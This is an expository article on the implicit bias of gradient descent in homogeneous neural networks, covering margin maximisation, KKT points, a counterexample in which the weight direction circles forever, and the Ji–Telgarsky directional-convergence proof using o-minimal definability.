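# Convergence of weight directions in deep homogeneous networks, and what it does and does not say about generalisation

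## Homogeneous networks and why only the direction of the weights matters

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training chooses the weights so that the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Most of these settings do badly on new data, but gradient-based training tends to find ones that do well. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because it isn't part of the training objective. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to describe this bias precisely.

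One influential approach studies what happens in training after the network already classifies every training example correctly. Under the usual classification losses, the weights keep growing without bound. For a large class of networks, the overall size of the weights does not affect which label the network predicts, so the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights. There are theorems about the direction in which the weights grow for networks of any depth, but their implications for generalisation, meaning low error on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, are much less settled.

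### Losses, gradient descent and gradient flow

In binary classification each training example is an input x_i (a list of numbers) with a label y_i that is either +1 or −1. Collect all the weights of the network into one long vector θ. The network turns an input x into a single number f(θ; x), and the sign of that number is the predicted label. The product

q_i = y_i f(θ; x_i)

is therefore positive exactly when the network gets example i right, and it is larger the more emphatic the answer.

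Training minimises a sum of losses, one for each example. The exponential loss is e^(−q), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−q)), the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that most practitioners use. On a badly misclassified example with q = −10, the exponential loss is about 22,000 and the logistic loss is about 10, but at q = 10 the two agree to within about two parts in 100,000. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, call the shared property a tight exponential tail, which means that the slope of the loss approaches a fixed multiple of e^(−aq), for some positive a, as q grows. Late in training every q_i is large, so only the tail matters, and results for one of these losses usually carry over to the other. They do not carry over to losses whose tails decay only polynomially, which lead even a linear classifier to a different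 limit.

Write R(θ) for the total training loss. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces θ by θ − η∇R(θ), where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇R(θ). Nobody trains networks this way, but the equation is much easier to analyse, and most of the theorems concern it. (Where the network has kinks and no ordinary gradient exists, the theorems use a generalised gradient, the Clarke subdifferential.)

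### Homogeneity, and what breaks it

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) for every θ and every x.

The standard example uses the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which lets positive factors straight through: ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Take a two-layer network without biases,

f(θ; x) = a_1 ReLU(u_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(u_m·x).

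Multiplying every u_j and every a_j by c multiplies the output by c², because each ReLU contributes one factor of c and a_j contributes another. The order is therefore 2. In a three-layer network a·ReLU(B ReLU(Ux)), where U and B are matrices, U, B and a each contribute one factor, so the order is 3. Doubling every weight multiplies the first network's output by 4 and the second's by 8. In general, the order L is the number of layers. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) point out in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that convolutional and max-pooling layers also fit the definition.

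Homogeneity has a consequence that nearly every proof in this area uses. Differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to c and set c = 1. The result is Euler's identity,

θ·∇f(θ; x) = L f(θ; x).

Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* show that, for ReLU networks, the inner product of each weight matrix with the gradient of f(θ; x) with respect to that matrix equals f(θ; x). Summing over the L layers recovers Euler's identity.

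Biases, the constants that most practical networks add inside each layer, generally destroy homogeneity. Consider a single neuron with two biases, a ReLU(u·x + b) + d. Scaling all four parameters by c gives c² a ReLU(u·x + b) + c d, so the first term grows by c² and the second only by c. The inner bias b doesn't cause this problem because u·x + b scales as a whole, so a network can have biases in its first layer and still be homogeneous. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also breaks homogeneity because Wx + x becomes cWx + x, where only the first term grows. Normalisation layers depart further from homogeneity because they rescale their inputs to a standard size, which cancels any change of scale in the weights just before them.

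This excludes most networks in current use, and two lines of work try to extend the theory to them. One lets different parameters scale at different rates. In the single-neuron example, multiplying d by c² and everything else by c restores a factor of c² in the output. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a theory that covers biases, skip connections and normalisation layers. The theory has to assume that the suitably rescaled weights converge, and the norm that training implicitly keeps small then involves only the fastest-scaling parameters. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, those are only the weights and biases of the last layer. The other line of work requires only approximate homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues,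 2025) requires the departure from exact scaling to grow more slowly than the output. Biases, skip connections and smooth activations such as GELU meet this requirement, but normalisation layers and softmax attention, the central operation in transformers, do not. When the requirement is met, the direction of the weights still converges, provided training first reaches a low enough loss.

### A loss with no minimiser

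Suppose some weight vector θ separates the data, meaning that every q_i is positive. Multiplying θ by c > 0 changes each q_i to c^L q_i, so as c grows, each penalty shrinks towards zero, and so does the total loss. Because the loss is a sum of positive terms, no finite weight vector attains its infimum of 0. The minimisers are, in Ji and Telgarsky's phrase, "off at infinity".

Wu (2025), in *GD converges to max-margin solutions*, notes that without a finite minimiser the textbook guarantees do not apply even to a linear classifier, where the loss is convex, because they assume minimisers in a bounded region. When the minimisers are at infinity, convex optimisation can be arbitrarily slow in general. Soudry and colleagues replace these guarantees with a short argument for the linear case. For any vector v that separates the data, the inner product of v with the gradient of the loss is a sum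 of strictly negative terms, so the gradient cannot vanish at any finite point. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the gradient to zero, so the weights must go to infinity.

Networks need more care. If L is 2 or more, the all-zero weight vector is itself a stationary point, and nothing guarantees that training separates the data at all. The theorems therefore begin at a moment when it already has. For the exponential loss the condition is that the total loss has fallen below 1, and for the logistic loss that it has fallen below ln 2. These are the values that a single example contributes at q = 0, so a smaller total forces every q_i to be positive. Training after that moment is the late phase. Euler's identity then shows which way the weights move. Under the exponential loss and gradient flow, half the squared norm of θ changes at the rate

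L (q_1 e^(−q_1) + … + q_n e^(−q_n)),

which is positive whenever all n examples have the right label. The weights always move outward. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that in the late phase the loss does go to zero and the norm does go to infinity.

None of this growth changes the classifier. Homogeneity allows the factorisation

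f(θ; x) = ‖θ‖^L f(θ/‖θ‖; x),

where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm. The first factor is positive, so the predicted label depends only on θ/‖θ‖, the direction of the weights. The norm sets how confident the network is, on its mistakes as much as on its successes.

That can mislead anyone who watches the loss on held-out data. A linear classifier's held-out loss eventually rises without bound if the limiting classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, and its error rate may still be falling as this happens. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Much of that fall is ordinary fitting, since training error was still 4% at epoch 50. From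 epoch 400, with training error below 0.1%, validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The rise in loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training, though continuing gained little.

### The margin and the max-margin problem

Many directions separate the same data, and the margin is the usual way to rank them. The margin of θ is the smallest of the q_i, the value on the example that the network gets right least emphatically. By itself it is useless for comparisons, because scaling up the weights inflates it. Dividing by the appropriate power of the norm fixes this:

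normalised margin = min_i q_i / ‖θ‖^L.

The normalised margin depends only on the direction of the weights. For a linear classifier f(w; x) = w·x, where L = 1, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. For a deeper network the two quantities are no longer equal. Lyu and Li note that in a fully connected ReLU network the normalised margin is still a lower bound on that distance, so a large margin keeps the boundary away from the training points. The true distance can be larger than the bound, so a direction with a larger normalised margin may not have a larger distance.

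Finding the direction with the largest normalised margin is equivalent to solving the max-margin problem, which is to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every training example. For a direction with normalised margin γ > 0, the shortest vector that satisfies the constraints has norm γ^(−1/L). This norm decreases as γ grows, so the shortest vector overall lies in the direction with the largest γ.

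Gradient methods use only first-order information, and what they can promise about such a problem is usually a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point. This is the constrained counterpart of a point where the gradient vanishes. To first order, no small move shortens θ without violating a constraint. Written out, the conditions say that θ satisfies all the constraints and that

θ = λ_1 y_1 ∇f(θ; x_1) + … + λ_n y_n ∇f(θ; x_n), with every λ_i ≥ 0,

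where λ_i may be non-zero only if q_i is exactly 1. When f is linear in the weights the problem is convex and any KKT point is the true optimum. For a homogeneous network in general, Vardi stresses, the conditions are necessary for an optimum but do not guarantee even a local one.

### The linear case

For linear classifiers the whole picture is known. Soudry and colleagues proved that on any linearly separable data set, with any exponential-tailed loss that meets mild smoothness conditions, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step, gradient descent behaves like

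w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the max-margin problem and the remainder r(t) grows far more slowly than ln t (for almost all data sets it stays bounded). Dividing by the norm leaves ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The direction converges, and its limit is the one with the largest margin, the same classifier that a hard-margin support vector machine computes on purpose.

The negative gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors y_i x_i, in which example i has coefficient e^(−q_i). Once the weights have grown enough that one example has q = 20 and another has q = 30, the first example's coefficient is about 22,000 times the second's. As the norm increases, only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, still contribute. The weights become a non-negative combination of those few examples, which is the KKT condition for the linear maximum-margin problem. Because that problem is convex,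 any solution that satisfies the condition is optimal.

The theorem covers w·x with no intercept. Adding an intercept b through an extra input that always equals 1 keeps the theorem valid, but the quantity minimised becomes ‖w‖² + b², so the resulting boundary generally differs from the one a standard support vector machine finds.

### Two points, worked out

The smallest interesting example has two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1. (Using a single label costs nothing here, since for a linear classifier without intercept a point x with label −1 is equivalent to −x with label +1.) The classifier is w·x with w = (w1, w2), and the exponential loss is

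R(w) = e^(−w1) + e^(−2 w2).

Any w with both coordinates positive separates the data. The max-margin solution is the shortest w with w1 ≥ 1 and 2 w2 ≥ 1, which is ŵ = (1, ½). It is also a KKT point because (1, ½) = 1·(1, 0) + ¼·(0, 2), with both coefficients non-negative and both constraints tight. The largest normalised margin is 1/‖ŵ‖ = 2/√5, or about 0.894.

Gradient flow splits into two separate equations, dw1/dt = e^(−w1) and dw2/dt = 2e^(−2 w2). Starting from zero, their solutions are

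w1 = ln(1 + t) and w2 = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

The flow initially moves along (1, 2), because the more distant point contributes more to the gradient, so the ratio w2/w1 is close to 2. The ratio then gradually falls towards ½.

| Time t | w2/w1 | Normalised margin | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.653 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.649 | 0.839 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.575 | 0.867 | 0.000125 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.550 | 0.876 | 0.00000125 |
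| limit | 0.500 | 0.894 | 0 |

At t = one million the loss is practically zero, but the ratio is still about 0.55. For large t, w2 is close to ½ ln t + ln 2, so w(t) is ŵ ln t plus a remainder that converges to (0, ln 2). This remainder becomes small only relative to ln t, so the ratio exceeds ½ by about ln 2/ln t. Getting within 0.01 of the limit takes t of about 2^100, or roughly 10^30.

### From training to generalisation in five steps

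The hope behind this research is to run the same story for deep networks and so explain why they generalise. As an argument it has five steps:

1. The direction of the weights converges.
2. The limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem.
3. The limit has a large normalised margin.
4. A large margin gives low test error.
5. Training comes close to the limit in a feasible amount of time.

For linear classifiers the first four have standard proofs, as long as the data allow a large margin in the first place. Soudry and colleagues supply the first two. The third follows from convexity, since a KKT point of the linear problem attains the largest margin the data permit. The fourth goes back to a bound that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, have since found its best possible form. If the inputs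 have length at most 1 and a linear classifier has normalised margin at least γ on all n training points, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set its error on new data is at most a constant times

ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The bound is informative only when the number of training examples n is much larger than 1/γ², where γ is the margin. If the best available margin is only about 1/√n, the bound is vacuous.

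The fifth step is already doubtful in the linear case, as the two-point example suggests, and adding a little nonlinearity does not fix it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) proved a similarly slow logarithmic rate for a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points. The linear proofs of the third and fourth steps also do not carry over to deep networks. The max-margin problem is no longer convex, so a KKT point may have a poor margin, and Vardi considers it unclear whether the known margin bounds for networks are tight enough to explain the amounts of data that suffice in practice. The question is which of the five steps still hold for deep networks, and under what assumptions.

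## What it means for a direction to converge, and an example where it does not

For a linear classifier there is an explicit formula for the weights late in training, and it shows at once that their direction converges and where it ends up. Nobody has such a formula for deep networks in general. The theorems instead offer statements of differing strength, and papers use the word "convergence" for more than one of them. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

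1. The training loss tends to zero.
2. The normalised margin tends to some value.
3. Every limit point of the direction is, after rescaling, a KKT point of the max-margin problem.
4. The direction has a single limit.
5. The path that the direction traces out has finite length.

A limit point is a direction that training comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. Directions are points on a sphere, which is closed and bounded, so there is always at least one limit point, and the direction converges exactly when there is only one. Under gradient flow, the direction changes continuously. It therefore cannot keep moving between two isolated limit points, because it would repeatedly cross the region between them and have other limit points there. So there is either one limit point or a continuum of them.

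A loss that tends to zero places almost no constraint on the direction, since scaling up any weights that separate the data achieves it. If the path traced by the direction has finite length, the direction converges to a single limit, because the distance left to travel shrinks to zero. The converse is false. For example, an angle that starts at 0 and moves forward by 1, back by 1/2, forward by 1/3 and so on converges to ln 2 but travels an infinite distance. If the direction converges, so does the normalised margin, because it is a continuous function of the direction. The KKT statement restricts the direction's possible limit points but does not establish that the direction converges.

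That gap matters because KKT points can easily form a continuum. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons and a single training input, the number 1, with label +1. Its output is a_1 ReLU(u_1) + a_2 ReLU(u_2). For any angle φ from 0 to 90 degrees, the weights a_1 = u_1 = cos φ and a_2 = u_2 = sin φ give an output of 1 with squared norm 2, and no shorter weight vector reaches that output. Every point on this arc solves the max-margin problem, so a theorem about limit points alone does not rule out the direction moving along the arc forever. A separate calculation shows that the direction does converge in this case. From positive starting weights, gradient flow multiplies a_1 + u_1 and a_2 + u_2 by the same growing factor and shrinks the differences a_1 − u_1 and a_2 − u_2 to zero, so the direction settles at an angle determined by the initial weights.

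### What Lyu and Li assume and prove

Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient flow applies, from the start of the late phase, to a homogeneous network of order L trained with the exponential loss. It also requires that, for each input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights (its slope is bounded near any point) and obeys a chain rule. Under this rule, along any path through weight space, the output changes at a rate equal to the inner product of the weights' velocity with any generalised gradient, at almost every moment. Smooth functions always obey the rule. It could in principle fail at the kinks in ReLU networks, but networks built from the usual layers obey it too.

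The result holds for any network width, any initial weights, and any data that the network has fitted. It also holds for the logistic loss, and for the cross-entropy loss with several classes if q_i is redefined as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others.

The first three statements on the list hold under these hypotheses. Nacson and colleagues had earlier proved convergence to KKT points for smooth homogeneous models, but they assumed, among other things, that the direction converges. Lyu and Li dropped that assumption, so their theorem covers every limit point instead of a single limit.

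### The smoothed margin

The proof follows one quantity through training. Write R for the total loss and ρ for the norm of the weights. The smoothed margin is

M = ln(1/R) / ρ^L.

It is the normalised margin with the smallest q_i replaced by ln(1/R). The two are close because the loss is a sum of n positive terms, the largest of which is e^(−q_min). The sum therefore lies between e^(−q_min) and n e^(−q_min). Taking logarithms gives

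M ≤ normalised margin ≤ M + (ln n)/ρ^L,

and the gap closes as the weights grow. For the logistic loss the numerator becomes ln(1/(e^R − 1)), which plays the same part.

The detour through the smoothed margin is necessary because the normalised margin itself can fall, even in the late phase. Take the two-point linear example of the previous section, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), and suppose gradient flow starts at w = (2, 1), which already points in the direction with the largest possible normalised margin, 0.894. Both examples have q = 2, so they carry equal weight in the gradient, but the second input is twice as long and so contributes twice as much. The flow therefore starts out along (1, 2). The normalised margin drops to 0.828 by about t = 14, then slowly climbs back. Over the same period, the smoothed margin rises from 0.584 to 0.749.

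### Why the smoothed margin never decreases

The direction of the weights is ω = θ/ρ, and the logarithm of their norm is s = ln ρ. The velocity of the weights, dθ/dt = −∇R, is the sum of a radial part, parallel to ω, which changes only the norm, and a tangential part, perpendicular to ω, which changes only the direction.

As in the previous section, half the squared norm grows at the rate Lν, where ν = q_1 e^(−q_1) + … + q_n e^(−q_n). The radial speed is therefore Lν/ρ, and ds/dt = Lν/ρ². The tangential speed is ρ‖dω/dt‖. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, so by Pythagoras

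−dR/dt = (Lν/ρ)² + ρ²‖dω/dt‖².

Now differentiate ln M = ln ln(1/R) − Ls:

d(ln M)/dt = (−dR/dt) / (R ln(1/R)) − L²ν/ρ².

Every q_i is at least ln(1/R), so ν is at least R ln(1/R). Putting ν in the denominator can only make the first term smaller. Substituting the expression for −dR/dt then gives

d(ln M)/dt ≥ L²ν/ρ² + (ρ²/ν)‖dω/dt‖² − L²ν/ρ² = (ρ²/ν)‖dω/dt‖².

The radial contribution cancels. What remains is a square, so M never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction is moving. The inequality becomes cleaner with s in place of t as the clock, which is legitimate because the norm always grows in the late phase. Since ρ²/ν = L/(ds/dt),

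d(ln M)/ds ≥ L‖dω/ds‖².

M is non-decreasing and cannot exceed the largest normalised margin that any direction attains, so it converges. The loss also tends to zero. Because M stays above its value M_0 at the start of the late phase, ρ^L is at most ln(1/R)/M_0. The weights therefore cannot be very large while the loss is still sizeable, which keeps the radial part of the gradient from fading early. If the loss levelled off above zero, the radial part alone would continue to reduce it at a fixed rate, contradicting the levelling off. Since the loss tends to zero, the norm must go to infinity, and the normalised margin converges to the same value as M.

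### From the inequality to KKT points

The quantity ‖dω/ds‖ is the tangential speed divided by the radial speed. That makes it the tangent of the angle α between the weights and the negative gradient. Integrating the inequality over the whole late phase gives

∫ tan²α ds ≤ (1/L) ln(M_∞/M_0),

where M_∞ is the limit of M. The right-hand side is finite and s runs to infinity, so there are arbitrarily late moments at which α is as small as one likes.

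At such a moment θ is nearly a positive multiple of the negative gradient, which is the sum of the vectors e^(−q_i) y_i ∇f(θ; x_i). So θ nearly satisfies the KKT equation, with each λ_i proportional to e^(−q_i). The KKT conditions also require λ_i to be zero for every example not at the margin. This holds approximately, for the same reason as in the linear case, and Lyu and Li bound the error by a constant divided by ln(1/R).

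So far this yields approximate KKT points at some late moments, perhaps nowhere near a given limit point. But for any limit point and any small distance ε, there is a late moment when the direction is within ε of that point. Consider the window after this moment in which s grows by a further ε. Lyu and Li show that ‖dω/ds‖ has a fixed upper bound in the late phase, so the direction moves by at most a constant times ε during the window. If the moment is late enough that ln M has less than Lε³ left to grow, then tan²α is at most ε² somewhere in the window. There are therefore approximate KKT points arbitrarily close to the limit point. A general theorem by Dutta and colleagues on limits of approximate KKT points completes the argument.

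Lyu and Li add a corollary that links this back to linear classifiers. If the gradients of the network's outputs are fixed at their values at the limit point and used as the features of a linear classifier, the limit point is the true max-margin solution for those features. This restates the result but can't be used to predict where training will converge, because the features depend on the limit point.

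### The MNIST experiment

In 2019 Lyu and Li also measured the normalised margin in practice. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using small random batches and no momentum. They removed all biases except those in the first layer, which keeps the network homogeneous, and divided the margin by the product of the norms of the layers. (A smoothed version of that ratio is also non-decreasing under gradient flow.)

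With a constant step size of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin kept rising, but by epoch 10,000 it was only about 0.00018. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so training with a constant step size soon makes very little progress. Lyu and Li therefore also tried a step size inversely proportional to the current loss, adjusted at each epoch so that the loss kept falling. This pushed the loss so low that ordinary floating-point numbers could not represent it, and they had to track its logarithm.

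| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10^(−10) | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10^(−15) | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10^(−20) | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10^(−120) | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−882) | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold after the network had reached perfect training accuracy. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem concerns gradient flow and the experiment used finite steps on random batches. A version with biases in every layer, which is not homogeneous, behaved much the same way, as did larger networks on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy did not improve, but the network became noticeably more resistant to small adversarial changes to its input, with little of that gain coming in the last 9,000 epochs.

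The experiment is weak evidence that the direction converges. The normalised margin depends only on the direction, and it more than doubled between epochs 935 and 10,000. The direction was therefore still changing at a loss of 10^(−120), far below what ordinary training reaches.

### Why the inequality stops short of a single limit

The length of the direction's path is the integral of its speed, ‖dω/ds‖, over s. The inequality bounds only the integral of the squared speed, which does not guarantee a finite length when s runs to infinity. Suppose the direction moves around a unit circle at speed 1/s from s = 1 onwards. The integral of 1/s² is 1, so the inequality requires M to grow by only a finite factor. But the integral of 1/s is infinite. By time s the direction has turned through an angle of ln s, which grows without limit, so the direction keeps circling and does not converge.

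The motion would be very slow. Each full turn multiplies s by e^(2π), or about 535, and since s is the logarithm of the norm, each turn raises the norm to the 535th power. If the norm starts at e, it has more than 200 digits after one turn. No experiment could distinguish such a direction from one that has converged, so only a proof can show whether the direction converges.

Papers have not always distinguished convergence to a single limit from results about limit points. Lyu and Li write that the weight vector "directionally converges to its KKT points", which their theorem does not establish if convergence means a single limit. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the smoothed margin to a wider family of training methods. They summarise the 2019 result as gradient flow approaching a max-margin classifier. This overstates the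 result in two ways, because it implies a single limit and because a KKT point need not have the largest margin. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, are more careful. They treat the theorem about limit points and the later proof of a single limit as complementary results, and for Adam and Muon they assume that the direction converges.

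### A direction that circles for ever

No argument from the same hypotheses can prove that there is a single limit, because Lyu and Li give a counterexample in an appendix to their paper.

The idea is old. In 1944 Haskell Curry described a surface with a spiral gully that winds infinitely often round a circle, so that a path of steepest descent follows the gully and has every point of the circle as a limit point. An explicit formula appears in Mahony (2004), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, a talk on joint work with Pierre-Antoine Absil and Ben Andrews. In polar coordinates (r, φ) on the plane, their "Mexican hat" function is

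H(r, φ) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) [1 − C(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))] for r < 1, and H = 0 for r ≥ 1,

with C(r) = 4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴).

The exponential factor makes a hill that flattens out towards the circle r = 1, and the sine cuts a spiral groove into its side. The groove winds faster and faster near the circle because 1/(1−r²) goes to infinity there. The factor C(r) keeps steepest descent on the curve φ = 1/(1−r²) once it is there. As r approaches 1 along this curve, φ grows without limit.

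This function is not homogeneous, and the spiral is in the position of the point, not in its direction. Lyu and Li move it onto a sphere. Take three weights (x, y, z) with norm ρ, so that the direction is a point on the ordinary sphere. Seen from above the pole, that point has coordinates (x/ρ, y/ρ) in the unit disc, with polar form (r, φ), and the equator is the circle r = 1. Now let every training example have the same value

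q(θ) = ρ^L (1 − H(r, φ)).

This is homogeneous of order L. Its normalised margin is 1 − H, which reaches its maximum of 1 at every point on the equator and nowhere else.

Gradient flow on the exponential loss moves the direction downhill on H. With K standing for a positive factor common to both equations,

dr/dt = −K (1−r²) ∂H/∂r and dφ/dt = −(K/r²) ∂H/∂φ.

The factor 1−r² is absent in the plane. It appears on the sphere because the surface is nearly vertical at the equator, so movement towards the equator looks shorter from above. For the flow to stay exactly on the curve φ = 1/(1−r²), this factor must cancel too, which requires a third power instead of the fourth in C(r). Lyu and Li keep the fourth power and omit the factor in the last line of their calculation. The direction still circles forever despite this slip, because the fourth power makes the angle run ahead of the curve by less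 than a quarter turn.

With the third power the motion is easy to follow. On the curve the sine is zero, so H = e^(−φ) and the normalised margin is 1 − e^(−φ). At the starting point φ = 2, r² = 1/2 and the margin is 0.865. After one full turn the margin is 0.99975, and each further turn divides its distance from 1 by 535, so the margin converges to its maximum. Meanwhile r approaches 1 and φ goes to infinity, so every point of the equator is a limit point.

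Dividing dφ/dt by ds/dt shows that, late in the flow, dφ/ds is close to e^(−φ)/L. So φ grows like ln s, and the direction moves at a speed close to 1/s, which is the case the inequality did not exclude. For L = 2, the norm has thousands of digits by the time the direction completes its first full turn.

The example meets every hypothesis of the gradient-flow theorem. It is locally Lipschitz, obeys the chain rule and is homogeneous, and its loss starts below 1 if the initial norm is large enough. The theorem's conclusion also holds, since every limit point is a KKT point and, in this case, a global optimum. Ji and Telgarsky point out that alignment holds too, meaning that the angle between the weights and the negative gradient tends to zero, even though the direction keeps circling. These hypotheses alone are therefore not enough to prove that the direction converges.

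Requiring more derivatives would not help, because versions of the function exist with any number of continuous derivatives. In *Non-Sufficiency of Smoothness in the Gradient Conjecture*, Gruen (2024) builds a related example, a smooth function whose gradient flow converges to a point along a path of finite length but winds round that point infinitely often. For a homogeneous network, the path that has to have finite length is the one on the sphere of directions.

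Real analyticity is a much stronger condition, requiring a function to equal a convergent power series near every point. Mahony recounts Łojasiewicz's proof from the 1980s that a gradient flow on an analytic function either goes to infinity or converges to a single point. This result does not show that the weight directions converge, because the weights go to infinity and ReLU is not analytic.

The Mexican hat is also nothing like a neural network, because the inputs play no part in it and no stack of ordinary layers produces its groove. A straight line from the centre of the disc to the rim crosses that groove infinitely many times. Definable functions, which include ReLU, max-pooling and the exponential, cannot oscillate endlessly like this. Definability is the only hypothesis of Ji and Telgarsky's convergence theorem that the example violates, and they use it to prove that the path of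 the direction has finite length.

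## The proof that directions converge at any depth

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction of the weights has a single limit, provided the following conditions hold:

- For each input, the network's output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights.
- The output is homogeneous in the weights, of some order L > 0.
- The output is definable in an o-minimal structure that contains the exponential function.
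- The loss is exponential or logistic, and the weights follow gradient flow.
- The total loss at the start is below 1 (exponential) or ln 2 (logistic), so training is already in its late phase.

The proof shows that the path of the direction on the unit sphere has finite length, which is the strongest of the five statements in the previous section.

The listed assumptions do not involve layers or neurons. Depth enters only through the number L, and the width can be any finite number. A NeurIPS reviewer of Ji and Telgarsky's paper observed that the main results hold for any function that meets the assumptions, even if it is not a network. The theorem therefore applies equally to fifty-layer and two-layer networks, and restricting it to two layers would not shorten the proof. It does not cover infinitely wide networks, because it is unclear whether they are definable.

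The condition on the starting loss is weaker than another reviewer thought. They suspected that it put the weights close to an optimal classifier already, but any weights that separate the data can be scaled up to meet it without changing their direction. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't require the direction to be near its limit.

### Which functions are definable

An o-minimal structure is a collection of subsets of the line, the plane, three-dimensional space and so on, called its definable sets. It must contain the solution set of every polynomial equation. Unions, intersections, complements, products and projections of definable sets must also be definable. The definable subsets of the line must be exactly the finite unions of points and open intervals. A function is definable if its graph is a definable set.

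The condition on the line is the main restriction. It rules out the sine function, for example, because if sine were definable, the set of its zeros would be too, and that set consists of infinitely many isolated points.

| Function | Definable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, ReLU, max-pooling | Yes, in every o-minimal structure | Finitely many polynomial pieces |
| Exponential, logistic loss, tanh, Swish | Yes, in a structure that contains the exponential | Wilkie proved in 1996 that such a structure exists |
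| GELU, arctan | Yes, in a larger structure | They solve suitable differential equations |
| Sine on the whole line | No | Infinitely many isolated zeros |
| sin(1/x) for x > 0 | No | Infinitely many isolated zeros near 0 |

Sums, products, compositions, inverses, maxima and derivatives of definable functions are definable, so a network built from definable parts is definable. In their expository paper *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025), Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues estimate that about 89% of the activation functions in one large survey are definable. The theorem requires definability only in the weights, with the input held fixed, so a network that first applies sines to its inputs still qualifies.

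A definable function of one variable switches between rising and falling only finitely many times, and it has a limit (possibly infinite) at each end of its interval. If it crossed some height k infinitely often near an endpoint, the set where it exceeds k would have infinitely many pieces, which definability rules out. The Mexican hat function is not definable because of its spiral groove.

The definability of the loss does not immediately rule out spiralling under gradient flow, because the path of the weights solves a differential equation, and Bareilles and colleagues point out that such solutions may fail to be definable. For example, the equations dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y have polynomial right-hand sides, yet their nonzero solutions spiral into the origin and cross every ray from it infinitely often. That system is not a gradient flow, so the proof has to use the fact that the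 weights follow a gradient. It does this with an inequality that relates the height of a function to its steepness.

### The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality in one variable

The slope of f(x) = x² shrinks toward zero near the minimum, so gradient flow slows down and never quite reaches it. Rescaling the height by taking the square root removes this flatness, because √f(x) = |x| has a slope of magnitude 1 everywhere except at the minimum.

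In general, a desingularising function Ψ is a continuous function with Ψ(0) = 0 and a continuous, positive derivative for positive arguments. The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality requires the rescaled function Ψ(f(x)) to have slope at least 1 wherever f(x) is small and positive:

Ψ'(f(x)) |f'(x)| ≥ 1.

For x⁴, Ψ(z) = z^(1/4) works. Łojasiewicz's original inequality is the case where Ψ is a constant times a power of z, and it holds for every analytic function. It fails for f(x) = e^(−1/x²), which is so flat at 0 that no power of it has slope bounded away from zero. Bolte, Daniilidis and colleagues (2008) recall this standard counterexample in *Characterizations of Łojasiewicz inequalities and applications*. Kurdyka's version allows any desingularising function, including Ψ(z) = 1/√(ln(1/z)), which turns e^(−1/x²) into |x|.

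With several variables, the length of the gradient replaces |f'(x)|. Under gradient flow, Ψ(f) then falls at the rate Ψ'(f)‖∇f‖², which is at least ‖∇f‖, the speed of the moving point. Integrating over time gives

length of the path ≤ Ψ(f at the start) − Ψ(f at the end).

The length bound does not depend on time, so a flow can run forever and still travel only a finite distance. *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (2023) gives the example f(x, y) = x³ − x²y, which has a line of critical points at x = 0. For this function we can take Ψ(z) = 3z^(1/3), so any gradient path along which f falls from 1 to 0 has length at most 3.

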